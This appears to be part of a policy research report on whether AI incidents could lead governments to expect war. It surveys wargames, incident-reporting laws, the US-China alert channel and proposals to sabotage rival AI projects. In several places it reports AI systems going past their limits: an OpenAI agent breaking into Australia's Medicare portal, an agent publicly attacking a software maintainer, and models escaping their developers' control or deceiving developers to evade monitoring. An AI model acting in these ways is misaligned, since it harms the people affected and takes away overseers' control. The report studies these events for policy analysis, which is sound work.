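| OpenAI agents on American government websites, reported September 2026: United States | Probably not | Probably not | No | Moderate | Proof that the agents reached sensitive systems and that the White House had to act before a certain date |
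| Espionage campaign using Claude, reported November 2025: United States | Possibly | Possibly | Probably not | Low | A briefing to Trump before he met Xi, or military preparations that officials linked to the campaign |
| AI-assisted attacks, autumn 2026: United Kingdom and United States | Possibly | Possibly | Probably not | Low | An emergency meeting of senior ministers, or an official finding that a rival state had attacked infrastructure |

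## How an AI incident could make leaders expect fighting

No government appears to have expected fighting after the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026. To expect it, leaders would have to connect an incident with an armed opponent, which they could do in at least four ways. The steps in the table are inferences from Brecher's definition.

| Route | Steps | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | A civilian system malfunctions; the damage resembles an attack; leaders suspect a particular rival; they expect another attack or consider hitting back | Leaders would have to form this view before investigators found the fault |
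| Military failure | An autonomous weapon harms another state's forces, or software reports an attack that is not happening; leaders believe a rival acted on purpose; they prepare to respond with force | Leaders would have to rule out an accident |
| Timing | Two states are already in a confrontation; a minor incident affects one of them; its leaders take it for the rival's next move | The incident would have to change what leaders already expected |
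| Preventive action | An incident reveals how advanced, or how badly controlled, a rival's AI project is; leaders fear it will soon be too late to stop it; they consider sabotage or a strike | Leaders would have to believe that an attack would work at a bearable cost |

### A malfunction mistaken for an attack

The most useful evidence on misattribution comes from four exercises that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions in which 11 to 14 players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials.

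The players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were arriving from around the world. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now taking over factories for unknown reasons.

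The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players thought the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

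The number of deaths was the same in each case, so the exercise supports the view that leaders' expectations of fighting depend on whom they blame as well as on the amount of harm. But the players also worried that China or another state would take advantage while the United States was busy, and they asked for ways to deter this. That fear could meet the hostility condition no matter who caused the attack.

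The exercises also give some reason to doubt the weakest step in this route, that leaders would have to act before investigators find the fault. Ministers can wait for the engineers if they think the danger has passed. The RAND players feared more attacks within days, and Smith and colleagues report that this uncertainty made them favour more aggressive responses. But the players also found several useful measures they could take whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. A government busy with these measures may find it easier to put off a decision about force.

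The players' talk of war is limited evidence of how leaders would react to an AI incident. In the scenario, the US government was already considering military options against the states it suspected, so the players did not have to think of force themselves. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected China. The scenario also involved an actual attack, though by software, and a grid failure would probably look less hostile. Every group played an American committee, so the exercises offer no evidence about how Chinese leaders would interpret the same events.

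Three European exercises gave officials less reason to suspect a state. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 15 to 20 senior officials at each session played cabinet members whose government had backed a fictional AI model, FlowGPT. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. Later, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights, so the government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT. One of the officials' main questions was when such attacks become a national crisis rather than a routine operational problem. With known criminals to blame, they were unsure whether to call the situation a crisis at all. The comparison with the American exercises is only suggestive, because the scenarios differed in many other ways.

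The order in which leaders receive information may matter too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory and only later added signs of foreign interference. This order is at least as plausible as RAND's. A rival's spies might well try to exploit a real accident, and investigators who found evidence of this could wrongly conclude that the spies had caused the accident.

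### When military software fails

If an armed drone crosses a border and kills soldiers, their country's leaders don't need to ask whether a private company or a government was operating it. They immediately have an opponent, and they need to find out whether the attack was deliberate.

The closest real case, which did not involve AI, occurred on 9 March 2022, when an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu without killing anyone. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and they have fought several wars against each other. India took two days to announce that it had fired the missile by accident, and later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return, but held back because an early assessment suggested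 that something was wrong.

This is encouraging, because few pairs of states seem more likely to assume the worst of each other. But the missile carried no warhead. If it had hit a barracks, Pakistani leaders would have been under much more pressure to respond before India explained itself. A strike by a weapon that chose its own targets could also be harder to explain, because its owners might not know why it had selected the barracks.

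Leaders may show more restraint when an attack destroys a machine but kills no one. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off air strikes on Iran at a late stage. He said the strikes might have killed 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. His decision gives little reason to expect similar restraint when a drone kills people.

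Military software that harms no one can still make leaders expect an attack if it gives a false warning. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers soon doubted the warning because the numbers on the screens kept changing and the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Independent evidence also helped end the Black Brant alarm in 1995. If an AI system combined all the sensor data into a single assessment and showed officers only the result, they could lose this independent check.

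NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a George Mason University study, found that an AI was less inclined to escalate than humans were, contrary to a separate worry that AI systems advising commanders might recommend force too readily. The study had a human team and an AI each act as the US National Security Council in a simulated conflict over Taiwan. The humans repeatedly tried to raise the stakes and show that they were willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The humans also moved from answering immediate provocations to larger strategic concerns, whereas the AI's priorities barely changed.

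A 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found less restraint. Five language models acting for imaginary countries all tended to escalate, sometimes in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now old, and such results probably depend heavily on the model and its instructions. Neither study tested a malfunctioning adviser, which is the case that matters here.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Speed weakens the best safeguard in the BrahMos case, which was the time Pakistani officials had to notice that something was wrong.

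### An ordinary fault during a confrontation

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. Iranian investigators reported that the unit had not realigned its radar properly after moving, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. The same mistake would probably have been harmless if Iran had not been expecting an attack.

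An AI incident could also happen at a dangerous time. Suppose a software fault stops the cranes at Taiwan's largest port. In an ordinary month, the port authority would call the supplier. If Chinese warships were surrounding the island for an exercise, Taiwanese leaders might reasonably wonder whether the fault was the start of a blockade. Fischerkeller argues that cyber operations become more dangerous once a crisis has begun. That argument would also apply to the crane fault, even though nobody had attacked the port.

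This route is the easiest to imagine, but it fits the ICB definition awkwardly. Leaders in a serious confrontation already think that fighting has become more likely, so they are already in a foreign policy crisis. The fault makes that crisis more dangerous but doesn't start a new one for a coder to record. The fault could trigger a crisis only if relations were bad enough for leaders to suspect an attack, but not so bad that they already expected one. But many rivals in protracted conflicts have relations like that for years.

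The Iranian case is also limited as evidence because a missile crew made the decision, while Brecher's definition concerns the highest leaders. Ukraine's leaders demanded compensation and an honest account from Iran, but there is no sign that they expected a war.

### Attacking a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that states would not let a rival build a vastly superhuman AI unopposed. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it, which might harm everyone. Other states would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and the fear of sabotage should discourage anyone from racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction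 of the nuclear age.

The means they described range from spying and covert interference with a model's training to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical strikes on data centres. They hoped the threat would be enough. To reduce the danger, they suggested that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, and that companies build large data centres far from cities.

An AI incident could lead leaders to consider attacking a rival's AI project. If an unreleased Chinese model escaped and broke into systems that experts had thought secure, American leaders would learn that the project was further ahead than they had believed and that its developers could not control it. Chinese leaders would learn the same from an escaped American model. Leaders who then discussed bombing a data centre would meet the hostility condition. It is less clear whether leaders considering covert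 sabotage would meet it, because they might expect the victim not to notice the sabotage or to tolerate it.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes have had different consequences. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is part of a crisis in the ICB data. The Stuxnet computer program, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. In all three cases, the target state had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China do, so an attack on a data centre in either country would be far riskier for the attacker.

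Critics doubt that the proposal would keep the peace. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned in 2025 whether threats of sabotage would make the competition stable. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that governments may not be able to tell how far a rival has progressed, since an important advance could come from a better algorithm rather than a larger data centre. They might then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence remained the best available option. They are probably right that it can work without perfect information, as it did in the Cold War, but a missile launch is much easier to recognise than dangerous AI progress.

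Preventive sabotage would also make misattribution more likely. If each government expects its rival to sabotage its AI projects, an accidental fire at a data centre, or a training run that collapses because of a programming mistake, might lead engineers to look for saboteurs and leaders to consider retaliation.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The main measure meant to prevent such misunderstandings is a channel for the United States and China to warn each other of AI incidents. An earlier meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. AI talks returned to the agenda with the leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026.

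Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he kept export controls on computer chips out of the proposal. President Xi then visited Washington, and at the end of the visit the two governments published separate texts, each with only a few sentences about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

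| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

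The different names matter less than they seem to, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) therefore does not limit the channel to systems that are smarter than people.

More seriously, neither passage defines an incident. An American official could not tell from them whether to report a model that broke into a Chinese company's computers, one that escaped but stayed inside the United States, or a theft of model weights. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

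An older agreement was much more specific. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. They also promised to warn each other when unidentified objects detected by their early-warning systems, or interference with those systems, could create a risk of nuclear war. The wording still left room for judgement, but a duty officer could act on it.

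Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", a promise that may matter more for military failures. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as a single page with little detail. It also quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability between the two countries last.

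On 10 November, Bessent gave a little more detail about the talks. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But Trump had told people in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

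Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC after returning that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Voice of America noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. "Involved" could also mean as little as an officer having ten seconds to approve a target that the software has chosen.

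### What an alert could prevent

A warning is most convincing when it comes from the government whose company is at fault, before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker would seldom announce itself. If Washington told Beijing on Monday that an American model had escaped and might reach Chinese ports, Chinese leaders would have much less reason to suspect an attack when cranes there stopped on Tuesday.

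The channel is weaker if the victim calls first. If Chinese officials ask whether the United States is behind a port failure, the American government will say no whether or not it was responsible. American officials would need to offer something that Chinese engineers could check, such as the model's activity records, and would have to persuade the developer to release them. The RAND players wanted a back channel with China before any emergency, partly so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. That would help here, because an engineer is more likely to trust records in a format the two sides have discussed.

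Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September agreement, argues that if leaders endorse cooperation but lack agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, they get "a channel rather than a process". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want the two governments to talk regularly. A message about an escaped model is of little use if the person who receives it does not know which ministry to alert.

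A government that calls may also get no answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. India did not immediately warn Pakistan about the stray missile it had fired. Governments tend to avoid such calls when they are embarrassed or angry, and a confrontation makes both more likely. In one of the RAND exercises, players pointed out that a rogue AI might also have compromised the telephone networks. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the article by Kelly and colleagues, has a project, CATALINK, to build a communications system that would keep working in such conditions.

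Alerting a rival to an AI incident could make preventive action more likely. A government that reports an escape also reveals what its most advanced model can do and how poorly its developers contained it, which might frighten the rival into considering sabotage. Both governments know this, so they have a reason to stay quiet about the incidents that matter most. An agreement not to exploit reported incidents might help a little, though neither side could easily verify that the other was keeping it.

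CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has argued that the lack of a clear public agenda lets the United States shape much of the dialogue. It also cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason regular communication has become more important. If Chinese officials come to see the dialogue as an American project, they may be less willing to use it when a Chinese model fails.

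### Why these routes may be improbable

Each route needs several things to go wrong together. Suppose one serious malfunction in five looks like an attack, and in one in five of those cases nobody finds the fault before leaders form a view. Suppose leaders then suspect a particular rival three times in ten, and half of those suspicions make them expect fighting. The chance that a serious malfunction makes leaders expect fighting is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.6 per cent. These figures are invented, but almost any plausible set would give a small result.

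Leaders usually have strong reasons to accept an innocent explanation, since it spares them a war. Pakistan, for example, waited even after a nuclear-armed enemy's missile landed on its soil. Exercises may exaggerate the danger, because their designers choose scenarios that will provoke discussion and the players bear no consequences. Even so, the RAND players wanted to cooperate with China once they learned that a rogue AI was responsible.

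This argument has two weaknesses. The first is that the steps are not independent. During a confrontation, people are more likely to see a fault as an attack, less willing to wait for engineers and quicker to suspect the rival. If the four chances rose to 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the combined chance would be about 14 per cent, 24 times the earlier figure.

A small chance per incident also adds up over many incidents. If each serious malfunction had a 0.6 per cent chance of making some government expect fighting, and the incidents were independent, 100 of them would give a 45 per cent chance that at least one did. Most of those governments would probably discover their mistake within days, and few would go on to fight. But even a brief, mistaken expectation of fighting would meet the hostility condition.

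## Other tests of a crisis, applied to the same incidents

No government appears to have put its forces on alert over the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, which is consistent with Brecher's definition. But Australia's government responded to the break-in at its Medicare portal with a review, a taskforce and plans for a new law. Classifying the break-in as something other than a foreign policy crisis does not help predict that response. Disaster researchers, lawmakers and AI policy specialists use tests that do not require governments to expect fighting, and one of these might predict such responses better.

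### Threat, urgency and uncertainty

The usual definition in research on disasters and public administration comes from a mostly Dutch group of scholars. Uriel Rosenthal, Michael Charles and Paul 't Hart set it out in *Coping with Crises* (1989), a book about disasters, riots and terrorism. They define a crisis as a serious threat to a system's basic structures or its fundamental values and norms, which forces people to make vital decisions under time pressure and great uncertainty. Arjen Boin, 't Hart and others often shorten this to threat, urgency and uncertainty.

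Threat and urgency closely match Brecher's first two conditions. Uncertainty replaces the expected hostilities in Brecher's definition and the surprise in Hermann's. It can concern what is happening, what caused it or what a response would achieve, and none of these requires an enemy. The January blackout would be a crisis for as long as ministers did not know what had failed or when the heat would return. If engineers found the fault on the first morning and could say when they would fix it, people would be just as cold, but ministers would face much less uncertainty and the blackout might no longer qualify as a crisis.

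The two definitions also differ in whose perceptions count. Boin and 't Hart write of a community that perceives an urgent threat, and that community could be a town, an organisation or a nation. A hospital can therefore be in crisis without the prime minister knowing. Their definition is more widely useful but harder to apply consistently, because coders can't rely on the diaries of a small group of leaders.

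A forecaster who switched definitions would also still have to work out who would take charge after an AI incident. In a 1993 article, 't Hart, Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin challenged the widespread expectation that a few leaders take over all decisions in a crisis. They described other common patterns, such as leaving decisions to people on the spot. Brecher had similarly found that Israeli leaders relied on medium-sized and large bodies.

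### Harm thresholds in Europe and California

Lawmakers have mostly defined reportable AI incidents by the harm they cause, because a company's lawyers cannot apply a test that depends on what a prime minister believes.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
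- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough for an AI incident to count as serious under the EU AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

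California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

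The law's definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This threshold matters for harm from such a risk and for a model that deceives its developer, but not for stolen weights or loss of control. If a developer loses control of a model, one injury is enough for that to count as an incident. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

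These thresholds determine when a company must report an incident to the authorities, but they are a poor guide to how leaders will react. If a rival state stole the weights of the most advanced American model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident in California, while a malfunction that injured one person could be. The theft would probably alarm a president much more.

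### China's emergency planning

China's revised Emergency Response Law, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (National People's Congress Standing Committee, 2024), defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious social harm and that requires emergency measures, so an event can qualify before it causes any harm. The law divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and social safety events, and grades all but the last into four levels according to factors such as the amount of social harm and how far it extends.

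The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 uses the same four classes. In the text that Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed, the accidents class includes cybersecurity and data security incidents as well as mining and nuclear accidents. Terrorism and emergencies involving foreigners come under social safety. The plan does not name AI in any of these classes, but Zhang and colleagues found it elsewhere, on a list of areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", along with earthquakes and infectious diseases.

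The standards committee TC260 adopted a more detailed guide on 15 September 2025. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the guide has ten categories of incident, including data leaks, cyberattacks and breaches of content security. Severity depends on business losses, harm to society, and the importance of the affected services and data. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* adds that companies should report incidents of Level 3 and above immediately. Chinese planners normally use Level 1 for the most serious incidents, so this probably covers all but the mildest.

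A case from early 2026 suggests that Chinese regulators act before serious harm occurs. Zhang and colleagues describe how OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. Neither Brecher's definition nor a threshold based on deaths would have predicted the restrictions, because there was no foreign enemy or disaster to respond to.

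Chinese officials do not seem to think these arrangements are enough. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called in September for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks.

### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked when an AI incident should lead to international coordination. They compared existing rules for AI, disease outbreaks, finance, aviation and other fields, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

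1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude incidents of this kind, such as military ones?
3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach the top two of five levels of severity?
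6. Does containing the incident require coordination between countries?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was this a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident falls into one of three groups. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* why the third criterion does not require confirmed harm. A developer may see that someone has stolen its model but never see what the thieves do with it, and by the time the harm is obvious it may be too late to intervene.

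The researchers then tried the criteria on ten incidents, asking at which step each would trigger a response and on what evidence.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked espionage using Claude | Escalate |
| Sexualised images of real people made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
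| AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israeli military's use of AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Russian-linked websites that planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

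Under the first criterion, they discarded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the shooting because AI might have helped to detect the danger but did not cause it. The military case failed the second criterion. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own, but they accept those in existing regulations, which often leave out military uses.

That exclusion makes their test almost the reverse of Brecher's. An AI system that picks targets in a war is among the most likely to make another state's leaders expect hostilities, but an assessor using these criteria would discard it early. The test also leaves out intent, because assessors can seldom establish it in the first hours and don't need it to decide whether countries should coordinate. The World Health Organization's rules likewise require governments to report certain outbreaks whether they are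 natural or deliberate. Intent does matter under Brecher's definition, because whether leaders expect fighting depends heavily on whether they think someone meant to do harm.

The ten results are a modest test because the researchers applied their own criteria to incidents they had chosen, and no independent panel had decided in advance which ones deserved an international response. It is also unclear how two of the cases, the Grok images and the psychological harm, passed the severity threshold. The researchers write that both reached it once they assessed many small harms together. But they also write that neither case reached the fourth of the five levels in any single category of harm, and that their method cannot add up harms across categories.

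### Harm with no beginning

The psychological harm raises a wider difficulty, because no single event caused it and it has no start or end date. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions". OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania.

Rules designed for single events handle an ongoing harm like this badly. It already affects many countries, so an assessor who counted that as a reason to escalate would escalate every week, and officials would soon stop paying attention. If the assessor never escalated, the authorities might miss a harm that affects hundreds of thousands of people. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and react when losses exceed a set limit. Governments would first agree on how to classify the harm, then have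 companies measure it continuously, and choose how large a rise should trigger a response. At present the developers hold most of the data, and each can in effect choose its own baseline.

The archive version of Brecher's definition has a similar safeguard, because it requires leaders' perceptions to come from a change in their state's environment. A steady half a million distressed users a week would not meet that requirement, but a sudden doubling might. Leaders would still need to see a deadline for responding, and even then they would probably have no adversary to fight.

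Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard have stretched the disaster researchers' definition in this direction with the idea of a "creeping crisis", a threat that develops over time while authorities fail to deal with it fully. The idea suits harmful chatbots well because it drops most of the requirement for urgency, but that also makes it a weak basis for predicting when a government will act.

### How leaders frame an incident

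The tests so far rely on features of an incident that an assessor can check. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for Chatham House, argue that the way people frame an incident determines whether others see it as an isolated failure or as a larger threat that needs an exceptional response, and also affects who has to deal with it. They give the example of British policymakers who framed COVID-19 as a security threat, which let them use resources that were otherwise unavailable.

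One of the three case studies is WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It disrupted British hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Political leaders reassured the public that the attack was global and had not targeted Britain in particular. People first understood it as a technical problem that many countries shared, and governments blamed a group linked to North Korea only after the emergency was over.

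The Australian case also supports the argument. Staff might well have called a minister sooner if OpenAI's first email had said that an AI agent had broken into a government website, instead of describing a "security vulnerability".

In a study of framing, Boin, 't Hart and Allan McConnell (2009) distinguished leaders who play an event down, leaders who present it as a serious threat, and leaders who use it as an opportunity to change policy. Richard Marles played down the Medicare break-in when he called its impact "relatively minor". Albanese presented it as a serious matter and as a reason for the AI law his government was already planning.

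Framing is less useful for a forecast made on the first morning of an incident, because leaders have not yet spoken. The evidence is also one-sided, because Wilkinson and colleagues chose three events that everyone already regarded as crises. Their cases cannot show how often an equally serious event stayed small because leaders described it calmly. A leader may also speak of a grave threat because the threat is grave, in which case the words reflect the leader's perception rather than cause it.

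How a government presents an incident could still affect whether its leaders expect hostilities. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to present AI crises as collective international threats, and to practise doing so in exercises. A port failure presented as a shared danger might count as a crisis for disaster researchers while giving leaders less reason to look for an enemy. If a prime minister instead called it an attack on the nation, a rival government might put its forces on alert, which could give the prime minister good reason to expect fighting.

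### Two incidents under every test

The table compares the OpenAI agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, a malfunction, with the espionage campaign that used Claude, a case of misuse. It applies each rule as if it had been in force when and where the incident happened. Gomez and colleagues scored the espionage campaign themselves, and the other results are inferences.

| Test | Medicare break-in | Espionage campaign |
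|---|---|---|
| ICB definition | Not a crisis | Probably not a crisis |
| Threat, urgency and uncertainty | Borderline for a few days | Unclear |
| EU "serious incident" | Probably not | Possibly, if the attackers took personal data |
| California "critical safety incident" | No | No |
| Chinese guide for AI services | An incident, probably of low severity | An incident, probably more severe |
| Eight criteria of Gomez and colleagues | Alert or escalate | Escalate |
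| Framing | A company's failure and a warning about AI | A new kind of attack, according to Anthropic |

California's law and the eight criteria differ most on these incidents. Neither incident is known to have injured anyone, and SB 53 requires death or injury for almost every kind of incident except a model deceiving its developer. Gomez and colleagues put the espionage campaign straight into the group for immediate escalation. Their reason is not obvious, since the attackers did not steal Claude's weights or ask for help with a weapon of mass destruction. Presumably the researchers thought Anthropic had lost control of its model when the attackers misused it.

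If so, the Medicare break-in should qualify too, because OpenAI's agent did something its developer had not wanted. But the researchers rated an agent's attack on a software maintainer as only an alert, even though that agent had also acted on its own. An assessor could settle the matter with the fourth criterion by grouping the Medicare case with the break-in at Hugging Face and the attempts on American government websites, because three similar events within a few months would look more serious than one.

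The European result depends on whether an incident breached fundamental rights. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so a theft of personal files could count even if nobody was hurt. The case is weaker for the Medicare portal, which held non-sensitive statistics. Gomez and colleagues complain that a developer cannot easily test for a breach of fundamental rights under time pressure, and lawyers could argue about either incident for months. The Code of Practice is easier to apply. If the Medicare break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had five days to report it, but it took about 30.

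Both incidents fit the Chinese guide because data leaks and cyberattacks are among its ten categories. The guide has a low bar for calling something an incident, so it separates serious incidents from minor ones mainly by grade. Spying on government agencies and chemical manufacturers would probably get a higher grade than an intrusion into health statistics.

The ICB definition differs less from the disaster researchers' definition than it might seem. When Albanese first heard of the break-in, he faced real uncertainty because nobody could tell him exactly what had happened. But the threat was modest and there was little time pressure. The case would hardly count as a crisis even without the hostility condition, so it cannot show which definition is better.

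Anthropic attributed the espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. This reduced the uncertainty, which weakens the case for calling the campaign a crisis under the disaster researchers' definition, but it also gave leaders a possible opponent, which strengthens the case under Brecher's. If investigators traced a blackout to a rival government, that would have the same two effects.

### With or without the hostility condition

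The case for dropping the condition is that it excludes most of what governments will have to deal with. Bhopal, Chernobyl and the January blackout would all be crises under the disaster researchers' definition, and so would many serious AI malfunctions, at least until someone found the cause. Planners could also start work at once, without knowing who was to blame.

However, a broader definition does not guarantee a better response. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler warned that AI incidents do not fit Australia's definition of a cyber incident, which covers damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that teaches someone to make a biological weapon damages none of these. The Medicare break-in did fit the definition, because the agent read non-public files. Officials were still slow to see what was unusual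 about it, and needed better ways to recognise such a case.

Dropping the condition that leaders expect hostilities would also remove the link to war. A pandemic, a riot and a missile crisis can all involve threat, urgency and uncertainty, but only in some of them can one government's precautions frighten another into attacking. A forecaster who grouped them together might learn how cabinets cope with pressure but little about when they put forces on alert. The 512 international crises in the ICB data would also be much less useful for comparison, since researchers selected each one partly because it met this condition. No dataset records threat, urgency and uncertainty for governments in the same way over a century.

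There is a long record of disasters, though, in EM-DAT, a database run by a research centre at the University of Louvain in Belgium. It covers natural and technological disasters since 1900 that killed at least ten people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. It does not cover what leaders perceived, its early records are patchy, and it would miss an AI incident such as the theft of a model's weights. But researchers could match it with the ICB data and count how many industrial and transport accidents since 1918 triggered foreign policy crises. That would give forecasters a rough base rate for accidents, which the ICB data alone cannot provide, without any change to Brecher's definition.
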